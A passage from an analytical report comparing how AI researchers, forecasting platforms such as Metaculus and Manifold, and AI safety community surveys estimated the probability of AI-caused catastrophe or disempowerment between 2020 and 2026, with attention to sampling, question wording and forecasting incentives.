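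The group that AI Impacts analysed may differ from the previous one in other ways. AI Impacts excluded 472 respondents, nearly a quarter, because they had been invited by mistake. Removing them makes the sample a better match for the intended population, but could affect the comparison with 2023 if similar people stayed in that year's results. Portfolio also reports the organisers' caution that researchers at the companies building the most advanced AI are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds names. Industry researchers and academics had matching medians in 2023, which is mildly reassuring, but "industry" includes many firms that don't build such systems.

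If concern did rise, the survey cannot show that reasoning models caused it. The survey took place fourteen months after the previous one, and respondents had known about reasoning models for only the last three. Their combined forecast for HLMI moved five years earlier, to 2042, but this continued a trend that began before those models existed.

### Comparing tail shares

Tail shares avoid the median's sudden jumps because they move by one percentage point when one respondent in a hundred crosses the threshold. But they are easy to misread in other ways. The table gives the shares from the AI Impacts surveys at three thresholds.

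| Question | Year | 10% or more | 25% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value question, "extremely bad" | 2016 | – | – | 3% |
| Value question, "extremely bad" | 2022 | 48% | – | 9% |
| Value question, "extremely bad" | 2023 | 38% | 10% | – |
| Disempowerment, three wordings combined | 2023 | 44–48% | – | – |
| Disempowerment, three wordings combined | 2024 | 51% | 26% | – |

The 10% and 26% figures come from different questions, as the first column shows, so they are not evidence that the share of researchers giving at least a 25% chance of disaster rose in a little over a year. Press reports make the questions easy to confuse. VentureBeat reported that one in ten participants in 2023 gave at least a 25% chance to "outcomes in the range of human extinction", which sounds like the disempowerment question, but the figure comes from the value question. The mean answer to that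 question was 9%, compared with 16.6% for the disempowerment wordings combined. The share giving disempowerment at least a 25% chance was therefore almost certainly well above one in ten in 2023 too.

The same mistake at the 10% threshold would produce a sharp fall and recovery, from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. The fall reflects a real change in the answers people gave, but the recovery comes from switching questions. Portfolio and Smartmania report only the disempowerment answers from the 2024 survey, so their figures can't show whether the value question's lower mean in 2023 was the start of a trend.

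"At least 10%" and "more than 10%" also cover very different numbers of people when so many answer exactly 10%. In the invented survey, 47 people answer 10% or more, but only 26 answer more than 10%. VentureBeat wrote that roughly half of the 2023 respondents saw a "greater than 10%" chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, depending on the question, although the survey had counted those who said 10% or more. Three years later, Portfolio reported that half of AI researchers put the chance at 10% or higher. Readers of these two articles would have had little reason to think anything had changed, while readers who saw only the medians would have thought the risk estimate had doubled.

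### The same median from very different groups

A median of 10% can also come from a group whose members give similar answers. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 large language models the "future AI advances" question. Their median answer was 10.0%, the same as the researchers' median in December 2024. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, whereas about a quarter of the researchers answered 25% or more.

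Kauk compares the models with the researchers surveyed in 2023. Which group gave the higher estimate depends on whether one compares medians or means. The models' median was 10% and the researchers' was 5%, but the models' mean was 10.2% and the researchers' was 16.2%. Very few models gave the high answers that raised the researchers' mean. As Kauk says, the models' estimates are not independent evidence about the risk, because they probably reflect training data that includes published surveys of experts.

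Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that the wide spread of researchers' answers makes it hard to believe that people who type 5% mean some tiny probability. If 5% stands for something below 1%, it is unclear what the many people who answer 10% or 50% mean. She does think many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for small fractions of a percent. Correcting those would leave the median and the share at 10% or more unchanged and hardly affect the mean, but it could greatly lower the geometric mean of odds. The median respondent in 2024 answered 10%, which is harder to explain as a rounded-up tiny number than 5% was.

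### Other signs of concern

Answers to other questions in the survey fit a small rise in concern better than a doubling. According to Portfolio, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, compared with 70% in 2023. The share who called AI spreading false information a substantial or extreme concern was 83%, down from 86% in 2023. In 2024, 46% said the same about powerful AI with badly set goals.

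Views on the pace of development may have changed among a minority of respondents. When asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who chose a much slower pace also nearly doubled, from 5% to 9%.

These results were 21 months old when they appeared. A Smartmania article about researchers' warnings after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 describes interviews with 12 current and former AI company employees and cites the survey as a broader sample. The survey does cover far more people, but they responded 19 months before the attack, so their answers can't show how researchers reacted to it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured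 slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. That is a larger share than the 34% who preferred a slower pace in 2024, but the questions differ, and a person can support slowing down without having raised their estimate of the risk.

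## Metaculus and Manifold, 2020 to 2026

AI Impacts surveyed researchers a year or more apart, so its figures don't show how estimates changed between surveys. On Metaculus and Manifold, anyone can join and revise an estimate on any day. Metaculus users submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy. Manifold users trade shares with a play currency called mana, and the price of a "yes" share serves as the probability. These sites could show whether estimates moved in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared, but people have published dated figures only occasionally, and a few dozen users can move a number that appears to represent hundreds.

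### Multiplying the Ragnarök answers

Metaculus has no long-running question on the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Writers calculate it from the Ragnarök series, which Tamay opened in October 2018. They multiply the probability of any global catastrophe, defined as a population fall of at least 10% within five years, by the probability that AI is the cause. Multiplying the result by the answer to the companion question on a 95% population loss gives the probability of near-extinction.

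Metaculus has produced two figures from the same forecasts. The *community prediction* includes everyone, whatever their record. The *Metaculus prediction* gives more weight to people who have forecast well before, typically on many hundreds of questions with known answers. In a forum post, *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022), Tamay published this second kind of figure for several causes of catastrophe and later updated it:

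| Date | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI near-extinction by 2100 | AI's share of the listed catastrophe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | 3.99% | 1.88% | 27% |
| June 2022 | 3.06% | 1.56% | 32% |
| September 2023 | 6.16% | 3.39% | 49% |

(The last column divides the AI figure by the sum of the figures for all causes in each version. The 2021 version listed fewer causes.)

Hadshar compared Metaculus's 3.99% with the 2.13% that superforecasters gave in the XPT. The Metaculus figure was probably well out of date by then. The version of the post that contains it cites nearly 2,000 predictions, and Metaculus's results page already showed 1,820 on 10 February 2021. By the time the XPT opened in June 2022, the Metaculus figure had fallen to 3.06%, so about half of the apparent gap between Metaculus and the superforecasters came from comparing different years.

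The estimate then doubled between June 2022 and September 2023, a period that includes the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There is no figure from the months in between, so it's unclear whether the rise came before or after either release. In Tamay's tables, the sum for all causes rose by about 31%, partly because the estimate for nuclear war went from 1.87% to 2.86%, and AI's share of that sum rose by about half. Together these account for the doubling. Forecasters hardly changed their view of how deadly an AI catastrophe would be. The near-extinction figure was 51% of the catastrophe figure in 2022 and 55% in 2023.

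This change is larger than any in the surveys of machine learning researchers over nearly the same period, when their median answers on disempowerment stayed the same. It may not mean that Metaculus users changed their minds. Tamay counted over 3,000 predictions in the series at one point and about 5,000 by the September 2023 update, so many of the forecasts behind the later figure were new. Some were revised estimates and others came from people forecasting for the first time, but the post does not separate the two.

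(The 2023 version also puts the total near-extinction risk from all causes at about 1.9%. This can't be right, because AI alone accounts for 3.39%. The total matches the June 2022 table, so it was probably left over from that version.)

### Before and after the first reasoning model

Tamay's skill-weighted figures stop in September 2023, a year before the first reasoning model. For the later period only community predictions are available:

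| Date | Any catastrophe by 2100 | AI as the cause, if one occurs | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| About February 2021 | 24% | – | – |
| About October 2024 | 30% | 30% to 37% | 9% to 11% |
| October and November 2025 | 33% to 35% | 27% to 28% | 9% to 10% |

The October 2024 figure is a range because the number was unsteady. The median for AI as the cause was 35% with 368 forecasters and 30% with 384. Tamay's question also stood at 37% around then. By the second half of 2025, with 410 forecasters, it was 28%.

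So the community's implied estimate of an AI catastrophe was about 10% both just after the first reasoning model was released and a year later. It changed little because forecasters came to see a catastrophe of some kind as more likely but AI as less likely to be its cause. No dated copies of these questions from 2026 are available, so the series cannot show whether forecasters reacted to that year's incidents.

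The 3% for 2022 and the 10% for 2025 in the two tables don't show that concern tripled, because only the first figure is skill-weighted. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post about the contradictions among such forecasts, puts the near-extinction risk from all causes at 12.16% using community predictions and 3.66% using skill-weighted ones. The 3.66% is the sum of Tamay's figures for September 2023, and AI makes up 93% of it. Giving more weight to people with good records therefore cut the estimate by more than two-thirds. However, those records are mostly on questions with shorter time horizons, and the same post cites an analysis that found Metaculus forecasts become less accurate as the horizon grows.

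### How a few newcomers move a median

A Metaculus community prediction is a *recency-weighted* median. The site keeps each person's latest forecast and sorts these from oldest to newest. The weight of the forecast in position $n$ is proportional to

$$w(n) = e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

To find the median, the site then adds up the weights from the lowest probability to the highest, stopping at the halfway point.

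The formula gives much more weight to new forecasts. On a question with 410 forecasters, the newest 26 carry half of the total weight, and on one with 1,700, the newest 55 or so do.

The question of whether an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people shows how much recency weighting can move a median. Its median fell from 57% with 230 forecasters to 45% with 241. If all the answers had counted equally, the 11 newcomers could have lowered the median by only three or four points, even by all answering 0%, because the middle half of the answers ran from 13% to 86%. Under recency weighting, however, the 11 newest forecasts carry 32% of the weight. If the older answers were spread fairly evenly, seven or eight newcomers answering below 45% could have produced the whole 12-point fall, even if no earlier forecaster changed their mind.

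That calculation doesn't prove that newcomers caused the fall. A revised forecast also counts as recent, so a dozen longtime users who had become less worried could have had the same effect. Separating the two explanations would require tracking each user's forecasts over time, and nobody appears to have published such an analysis for these questions.

Between October and November 2025, the estimate for a catastrophe from any cause rose from 33% to 35%, while the number of forecasters stayed at 413. This rise is harder to attribute to newcomers because, unless some forecasters left as others joined, existing forecasters must have raised their estimates. Forecasters do seem to leave, however, since the displayed count on the extinction question fell from 1.8 thousand to 1.7 thousand in the same month.

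Recency weighting also corrects for stale forecasts less than its name suggests, because the weights depend on the order of the forecasts and not their age. If everyone stops forecasting on a question, the figure doesn't change. A flat line on Metaculus can therefore mean either that forecasters reconsidered and still agreed or that no one updated their forecast. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes a Metaculus question on the date of an AI disaster whose median stayed between 2035 and 2037 for over a year, and suggests that this was partly due to a shortage of new predictions.

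Forecasters also see the current median and each other's comments before they answer, so the estimates of hundreds of forecasters who have read the same few comments are not independent. The forum post on contradictory forecasts quotes a very active user who thought one of his comments had arguably changed the community's estimates by about 10%, though he didn't say whether he meant percentage points.

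### One per cent for extinction

Far more people have answered the simpler question, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), which covers extinction from any cause. A trader on Manifold, apparently writing in 2023, cited its forecast as 1.4%. The forecast was 0.3% when the forum post on contradictory forecasts appeared, after the autumn 2023 researcher survey, and 1% in October and November 2025. There is no dated value from just before ChatGPT's release to compare with these. The rise from 0.3% to 1% might be smaller than it looks, because 0.5% would appear as 1% if the site was rounding to whole numbers.

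The post treats 0.3% for extinction and 12.16% for near-extinction as a contradiction. They could both be right if small groups of survivors nearly always recover. Metaculus has a question on something close to this, the chance that humanity dies out within 20 years of falling below 400 million people. In November 2025 the answer was 22%, from 44 forecasters. Multiplying the four community answers for AI gives

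$$0.35 \times 0.28 \times 0.45 \times 0.22 \approx 1\%$$

which matches that month's figure for extinction. The match is partly luck, since the 45% is from about a year earlier, the 22% covers every cause, and other risks should add something to the total. But it shows that a low estimate for extinction can be consistent with a much higher one for AI catastrophe. The earlier figures are harder to reconcile. Even if only 22% of near-extinctions became extinctions, 12.16% would imply 2.7%, about nine times the 0.3% that forecasters gave.

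A newer question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), copies the XPT's definition of AI extinction. It opened in August 2024, and in October 2025 its 76 forecasters had a median of 2%. This is between the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, and twice the 1% for extinction from all causes combined. The newer question also counts outcomes with a few thousand survivors, but that could explain the higher estimate only if forecasters thought such outcomes were about as likely as one with no survivors. A simpler explanation is that different people answered. The question belongs to a set specifically about AI risk, which people worried about AI are more likely to find.

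Forecasters also disagree more strongly than the median shows. In October 2024, 70 forecasters' answers to Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* had a median of 1% but a mean of 13.2%, so the upper half of the answers must have averaged about 25% or more.

### What a Manifold price measures

In June 2026, the month before the Hugging Face attack, traders on Manifold put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 at 14%, seven times the median on lbiii's question. A user called Dillard created the market, and 814 people had traded in it. In a similar market created by a user called Bills, 209 traders put the chance of extinction before 2060 at 12% that same month. There are no dated prices for either market around the releases of ChatGPT, GPT-4 or the first reasoning model, and none at all for the older market on AI wiping out humanity before 2030. We therefore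 can't tell from Manifold's prices whether its users became more worried.

Buying "yes" on Manifold raises a market's price and buying "no" lowers it, until nobody thinks another trade is worth making. A price of 14% from 814 traders therefore depends on the last participants willing to trade and how much mana they have, and is not an average of 814 opinions. According to *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), many Manifold bots automatically buy shares once the price is low enough, or trade on small differences between nearly identical markets, so similar prices in two markets may reflect one opinion and a bot's trades.

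The larger problem is that almost nobody has a reason to correct a wrong price. Traders who buy "yes" in an extinction market can't collect if they are right, because they will be dead. They can profit only by selling their shares to other traders after the price rises, which rewards guessing what other traders will think.

Someone who buys "no" can collect, but only after a very long wait. If a "no" share costs $c$ and pays 1 after $T$ years, the annual return is

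$$r = \left(\frac{1}{c}\right)^{1/T} - 1$$

A "no" share bought at 90 cents returns 0.14% a year if it pays out after 74 years. At the June 2026 prices, a "no" share returned about 0.2% a year in the 2100 market and 0.4% in the 2060 market. A trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would pay less than 3 cents for a share certain to pay 100 cents in 2100. Even someone sure that humanity will survive therefore has no financial reason to push the "yes" price down from 14%, or even from 50%.

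This explains an odd pattern on the shorter markets. In the comments on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030*, a trader noted that the price was lower than in the market on AI wiping out humanity by the same year, although AI is only one way to go extinct. Suppose the prices were 7% for extinction from any cause and 10% for extinction from AI. Buying "yes" on the first and "no" on the second would cost 97 cents and pay 100 cents if humanity survived. Over seven years, that profit is only about 0.4% a year, so the mispricing can last. The trader who commented partly blamed the *conjunction fallacy*, people's tendency to find a detailed story more likely than the general event that includes it.

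For these reasons, the forum post *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* concludes that extinction prices "trade more like opinion polls". That seems right for the 2100 market. As a poll, it has an unusual flaw, because people with more mana have more influence and may leave the market without a trace.

### Incentives on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids the problem of locked-up money, because users don't have to pay to forecast. It still can't reward anyone for predicting extinction. Under a standard logarithmic score, a forecaster who believes the probability is $q$ and reports $p$ expects

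$$q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

This is highest when $p = q$, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. But if humanity dies out, nobody receives the first part of the score. Only $(1-q)\ln(1-p)$ remains, which is highest at $p = 0$, whatever the forecaster believes. One Metaculus user recommended this strategy in a comment labelled "pseudo humorous".

Few people are likely to follow it on questions about 2100, because honest forecasters have almost nothing to lose either. In the discussion of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, one commenter guessed that Metaculus has a 6% chance of existing in 2100, that a given user has a 1% chance of being alive, and that a surviving user would have a 15% chance of still caring. Multiplied together, these give a chance of about one in ten thousand that the points will matter then to the person who earned them. Another commenter replied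 that users have a somewhat better chance of living that long, but this doesn't change the conclusion much.

The weak incentives probably make forecasters careless more than dishonest. They should distort the Ragnarök questions less than the extinction question, because most forecasters would survive a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity and someone could still award the points. A user who wants to look good within a few years has more to gain from gaming questions that close in 2030.

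### Attempts at repair

Manifold has at times lent traders part of the mana they had invested, to use elsewhere while a market stayed open. These loans make "no" shares easier to hold, but they don't help people who buy "yes" in an extinction market. There seems to be no published comparison of extinction prices with and without loans.

Another approach, proposed by Scrooge McDuck, is to run markets on smaller numbers of deaths from AI, so that traders will live to see the outcome. In other kinds of disaster, such as wars and epidemics, each step up in size is rarer by a roughly similar factor, so the frequency of small disasters can help estimate the frequency of large ones. The method fails if an AI catastrophe would come without smaller ones first, which many of the most worried people expect. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* was at 5% in March 2025, with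 seven traders. One commenter points out that in most of the ways this could happen, AI kills everyone, so the market can only pay out in the unusual cases where half a billion people die and Manifold keeps running.

In *AI doom markets*, Kendiukhov created markets on what people will say, including one on whether a well-known pessimist will claim to be more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. That market can resolve while its traders are still alive, but they are forecasting one man's statements, not the risk itself.

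The organiser of Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct* promises to poll experts in 2100 on what probability people should have given in 2023 to extinction, or something worse, from AI before 2075. The price was 38% in September 2025, with 17 traders. Because the market settles only if humanity survives, traders are not penalised for being right about extinction. But the experts would know that the disaster had not happened, which could easily make it seem less likely than it was. Traders also have to wait 75 years for the result, and one asked what would happen if the organiser died before then.

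*Conditional* questions link extinction to earlier events, much as the cruxes in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did. lbiii's question belongs to a set of these on Metaculus, and Manifold has a version of it. In May 2026, the price of AI extinction on Manifold was 45% if people shut down an AI system before 2050 for seeking power, and 13% if they didn't. Only two people had traded in the market, so these prices mean little.

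Reciprocal scoring, the XPT's method of rewarding people for predicting each other's forecasts, gives results quickly and doesn't depend on anyone surviving a catastrophe. It would be hard to use on an open platform, because anyone can see the community's forecast. The evidence that it identifies better forecasters also comes from short-range questions.

The newest option is to have AI systems make the forecasts, since they need no reward and can answer any number of linked questions. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. They did worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Both they and the best human forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 they gave only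 a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year.

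## Estimates inside the AI safety and effective altruism communities, 2020 to 2026

People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates than machine learning researchers or Metaculus users do. In the main surveys and forecasts from this community between 2020 and 2026, the typical estimate of the probability of a permanent AI disaster was between 10% and 30%, compared with 5% to 10% in the AI Impacts surveys. The community's estimates look fairly steady over the period, but each organiser asked different people a different question.

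| Date | Group | Invited → replied | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | AI safety and governance researchers | 135 → 75 (56%) | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| | | | The same, within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| May 2021 | Staff working on long-term AI risk | About 117 → 44 (38%) | Future drastically worse because of too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
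| | | | Future drastically worse because AI does not do what its deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
| September 2022 | Samotsvety, a forecasting group | 11 members | Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, if no earlier catastrophe | 25% (one combined figure) | |
| February 2026 | Attendees of a summit on existential risk | 59 published answers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

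### Two surveys nine months apart

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to researchers at about a dozen organisations, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff are known for their pessimism about AI. They defined existential catastrophe broadly, to cover extinction, wars that would not have happened without AI, and a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

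The median estimate was 10%, rising to 25% if effective altruists and like-minded people did no further work on AI safety. The respondents apparently expected their community's work to remove more than half of the risk.

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to four of the same organisations and to OpenAI, DeepMind and some people who had recently left OpenAI. His second question covered only AI systems that fail to do what the people deploying them intended. That should be less likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind, but the median answer was 30%, three times the 2020 figure.

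Chance is an unlikely explanation. If answers varied about as much as they did at the 2026 summit, chance would typically move the difference between the two means by about five points, and the actual difference was 17. Opinion probably didn't change that much in nine months either. There are better explanations in how the organisers ran the surveys:

- MIRI staff made up about 19% of the respondents who named an employer in 2021, compared with 2% in 2020. The five from MIRI gave a mean of 80%. Without them, the 2021 mean would have been about 35%, which is still well above 23%.
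- The 2020 respondents chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger, who let people type any number, thought this list made low answers seem normal.
- Bensinger's own views were well known, and he warned that some respondents might have been influenced by them or by a forum debate he had just taken part in.

These two are the closest pair among the community's surveys, and their medians differ by a factor of three. A similar difference between any other two surveys is therefore weak evidence that people changed their minds.

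### Samotsvety's forecasts

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with strong records on public forecasting sites, a few of whom are superforecasters. It published its members' AI forecasts nearly three months before ChatGPT appeared (Samotsvety, 2022). Eli Lifland, one of the founders, collected 11 estimates of the chance of an AI takeover, which ranged from 3% to 91.5%. He dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest, which gave 25%. Members were asked to assume that no other catastrophe would happen before AI became advanced enough for a takeover. If they put the chance of such a catastrophe at 10%, for example, their overall estimate for a takeover would be 22.5%.

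Some members had recruited others through social connections, so Lifland calculated a separate figure for the five who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined. They put the chance of takeover at 14%. They put the chance of "transformative" AI by 2100 at 86%, slightly above the whole group's 81%, so the disagreement is about what such AI would do. Dividing the takeover estimates by these figures gives the chance of takeover if transformative AI arrives, which is roughly 16% for the five and 31% for the whole group.

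The 14% is not robust, though. It comes from only five forecasts, or three if Lifland dropped the highest and lowest here too, and several of the five forecasters had become more involved in effective altruism since joining.

In a January 2023 update, Samotsvety (2023) covered only the arrival of artificial general intelligence, so there is no Samotsvety risk estimate from after ChatGPT to compare with the 25%. The group reported that members had discussed how much to worry about selection effects in the arguments they encountered, and that those who found AI interesting might have been more likely to take part.

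In the comments on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, a forum copy of the 2022 post, a reader asked why the 25% was about ten times Metaculus's figure. Part of the answer is that the Metaculus question requires the death of 10% of humanity, which a takeover need not cause. Lifland replied with a guess that fewer than a fifth of Metaculus users who forecast on AI had put in effort equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which Samotsvety's members had discussed section by section over several weekly meetings. A superforecaster in the same discussion agreed that superforecasters sometimes don't try as hard as they could, but noted that Samotsvety is less diverse than Metaculus and combines forecasts using simpler methods.

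### Surveys that don't fill the gap

No comparable estimate seems to exist for the years between Samotsvety's forecast and the 2026 summit. Users of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, have run a community survey for more than a decade. It has asked for the probability that humanity will reach 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people. The question covers catastrophes from any cause, so the answers aren't estimates of AI risk.

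The LessWrong surveys are also very hard to compare across years because the respondents changed so much. According to *2023 survey results* (2024), responses rose from 61 in 2020 to 186 in 2022 and 558 in 2023, and the organiser experimented with advertising the survey in different places. About 65% of 2023 respondents said they had never taken an earlier survey. However, an identification code lets the organiser match some people's answers across years, which could show whether individuals had changed their minds.

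A survey sent to 45 leaders of effective altruist organisations before a private meeting in 2023 received 41 responses. On average, respondents thought 47% of the movement's resources should go to reducing existential risk from AI. This is weak evidence of how likely they thought a disaster was, since someone could want that much spent on a 5% risk. The organisers also wrote to 54 AI safety specialists, and 19 replied. All 19 were concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, but the questions were mainly about recruitment and how the field should relate to effective altruism.

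### The February 2026 summit

The summit's organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". They published the answers of the 59 people who consented. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Nine people said 70% or more, and nobody said less than 5%.

The summit question is worded much like AI Impacts' disempowerment question, so this is the best available comparison between the community and machine learning researchers. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 26% of researchers gave a probability of at least 25%, compared with at least half of the summit attendees. The mean was 18% among researchers and 34% among attendees. AI Impacts mostly asked without a deadline, which should have raised the researchers' estimates, so the real gap may be slightly larger.

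The summit's 25% is harder to compare with earlier community figures. It is two and a half times the 2020 median, despite having a deadline and a somewhat narrower outcome, so concern might seem to have risen sharply. But it is also slightly below the 30% of 2021, which might suggest that nothing changed. Attendees also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put extinction below 10% but considered permanent disempowerment a significant possibility, and thought it might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The 2020 and 2021 questions asked how much of the future's value would be lost, so these two attendees might have given much lower answers to them.

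Critics questioned how representative the attendees were. One wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they held a particular set of views, given them memos by central figures who shared those views, then polled them and announced that leaders in the field agreed. He thought the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another commenter listed five camps he thought mattered, including MIRI, academic machine learning and campaigners for a pause. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had been decently represented.

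The organisers accepted that a summit on existential risk attracts people who already think the risk is serious. They were less convinced that the memos had influenced the survey answers. They said that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading them, although the organisers did not have full data on this. Comparing early answers with late ones would be a simple way to test whether the memos had an influence.

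The objection is stronger for the survey's results on priorities than for its risk estimate. The memos the critic had in mind were about people using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing that. Most attendees had presumably thought about the probability of disaster for years. Still, some may have counted a permanent AI-backed dictatorship as "human disempowerment", and reading the memos could then have raised their risk estimates too.

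### Joining and leaving

The simplest explanation for the high numbers is that people who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to work on preventing it. A commenter on a forum copy of AI Impacts' results estimated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond to a survey as others, it would find that about 40% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of disaster when the true share was about 20%. Concern about AI affects who chooses to work on AI safety much more than it affects who answers a survey.

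The 100 invented researchers used earlier to explain the December 2024 survey had a median of 5% and a mean of 15.7%. If, compared with those who answered less than 10%, those who answered 10% are three times as likely to enter AI safety and those who answered 25% or more are nine times as likely, the people who enter the field have a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, the same as the summit attendees. These ratios are made up, but they show that selection could produce the whole gap without anyone changing their mind after joining. The least worried researchers may be even less likely to enter the field than these ratios imply, because about 9% of the invented entrants would answer 0% or 1%, and nobody at the summit did.

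*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports a similar difference in the 2012 and 2013 answers to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. People in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI gave about a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe, and ordinary technical researchers gave about 7%.

People leaving could also keep a group's median estimate steady. Suppose five members put the risk at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Each then lowers their estimate by ten percentage points, so the median falls from 30% to 20%. If the two least worried members then leave, the median of the remaining three is 30% again, and a survey would show no change even though all five had become less worried.

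None of the community surveys followed up people who had left the field, so there is no measure of how often this happens. The 2020 survey shows that people can become less convinced of a particular danger and stay in the field. In that survey, 69% of respondents said they gave a lower probability to a single AI system rapidly taking over the world than they had when they entered the field. Some may have come to see other kinds of AI disaster as more likely.

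### Social influence

Estimates in Bensinger's survey differed greatly depending on where respondents worked. On the question about AI not doing what its deployers intended, the median was 70% among MIRI staff and 26% among OpenAI staff. Colleagues may persuade each other, or organisations may hire people who already agree with them. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

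Members of the community have argued that social pressure lowers their estimates. Bensinger wrote that someone who calls a risk unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crackpot. One commenter remembered feeling uneasy about giving 65% in an anonymous survey when he thought respected effective altruists would say 10%. If this pressure is common, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than public statements. Bensinger's survey did, but another commenter pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had not.

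Members may also overestimate how much they agree. Bensinger predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical safety problems above 10%. In 2021, 11 of the 19 he could check (58%) did so. He thought changes in the field since 2017 partly explained the shortfall, but also said the result cast doubt on his original claim.

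The wide range of answers is evidence against strong pressure to conform. The middle half of the summit estimates covered 36 percentage points, compared with 19 among machine learning researchers in 2023. Lifland said he would have worried about herding if Samotsvety's range had been too narrow. No one in the summit results thought the risk was tiny, but selection explains that as easily as conformity does. One reader of the 2021 results suggested asking people for two estimates, one based on the arguments alone and one that also takes other people's opinions into account. The difference would show how much respondents defer to each other.

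### Knowing the arguments

The community's most common defence is that its members have studied the subject and others have not. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some support for this. In its survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the link could arise even if reading changes nobody's mind.

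Samotsvety's experience looks like better evidence, because its members read Carlsmith's report together. Almost all of them gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, though Lifland had expected "tons of skepticism".

Good Judgment's superforecasters gave Carlsmith's full argument a median probability of 0.3% in the same month that Samotsvety published its forecasts. Open Philanthropy had paid for their review of the report, so lack of effort is a less convincing explanation for their low estimate. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration also hardly changed their estimates after weeks of study, although the organisers had chosen them for their scepticism.

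People with good forecasting records can study the same argument and reach estimates more than ten times apart. Differences in knowledge may partly explain why safety researchers' estimates differ from those of people who have never considered the question, but they don't explain why Samotsvety and Good Judgment's reviewers disagreed so strongly. Earlier involvement in effective altruism seems to explain only part of that disagreement, since even the five Samotsvety members with little involvement gave a 14% chance of an AI takeover by 2100. Those five had discussed the report with colleagues who were mostly more worried, while Good Judgment's reviewers had at first worked alone.

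## How the 2022 tournament's short-run forecasts turned out

Samotsvety's members and Good Judgment's reviewers all had good forecasting records, so a good record alone doesn't show whose view of AI to trust. The XPT allows a closer test, because its participants forecast AI's progress over the next few years as well as the risk of catastrophe by 2100. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the short-run forecasts with the outcomes. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. But neither group was more accurate overall, and the most accurate people were no more or less worried about catastrophe than the rest.

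### Which questions had answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The tournament had 59 questions, but many had several deadlines, which presumably explains the total of 172. The 38 resolved questions were about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

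Participants had a financial reason to take these questions seriously. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the organisers had set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030.

The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to four AI results that came about:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
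| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

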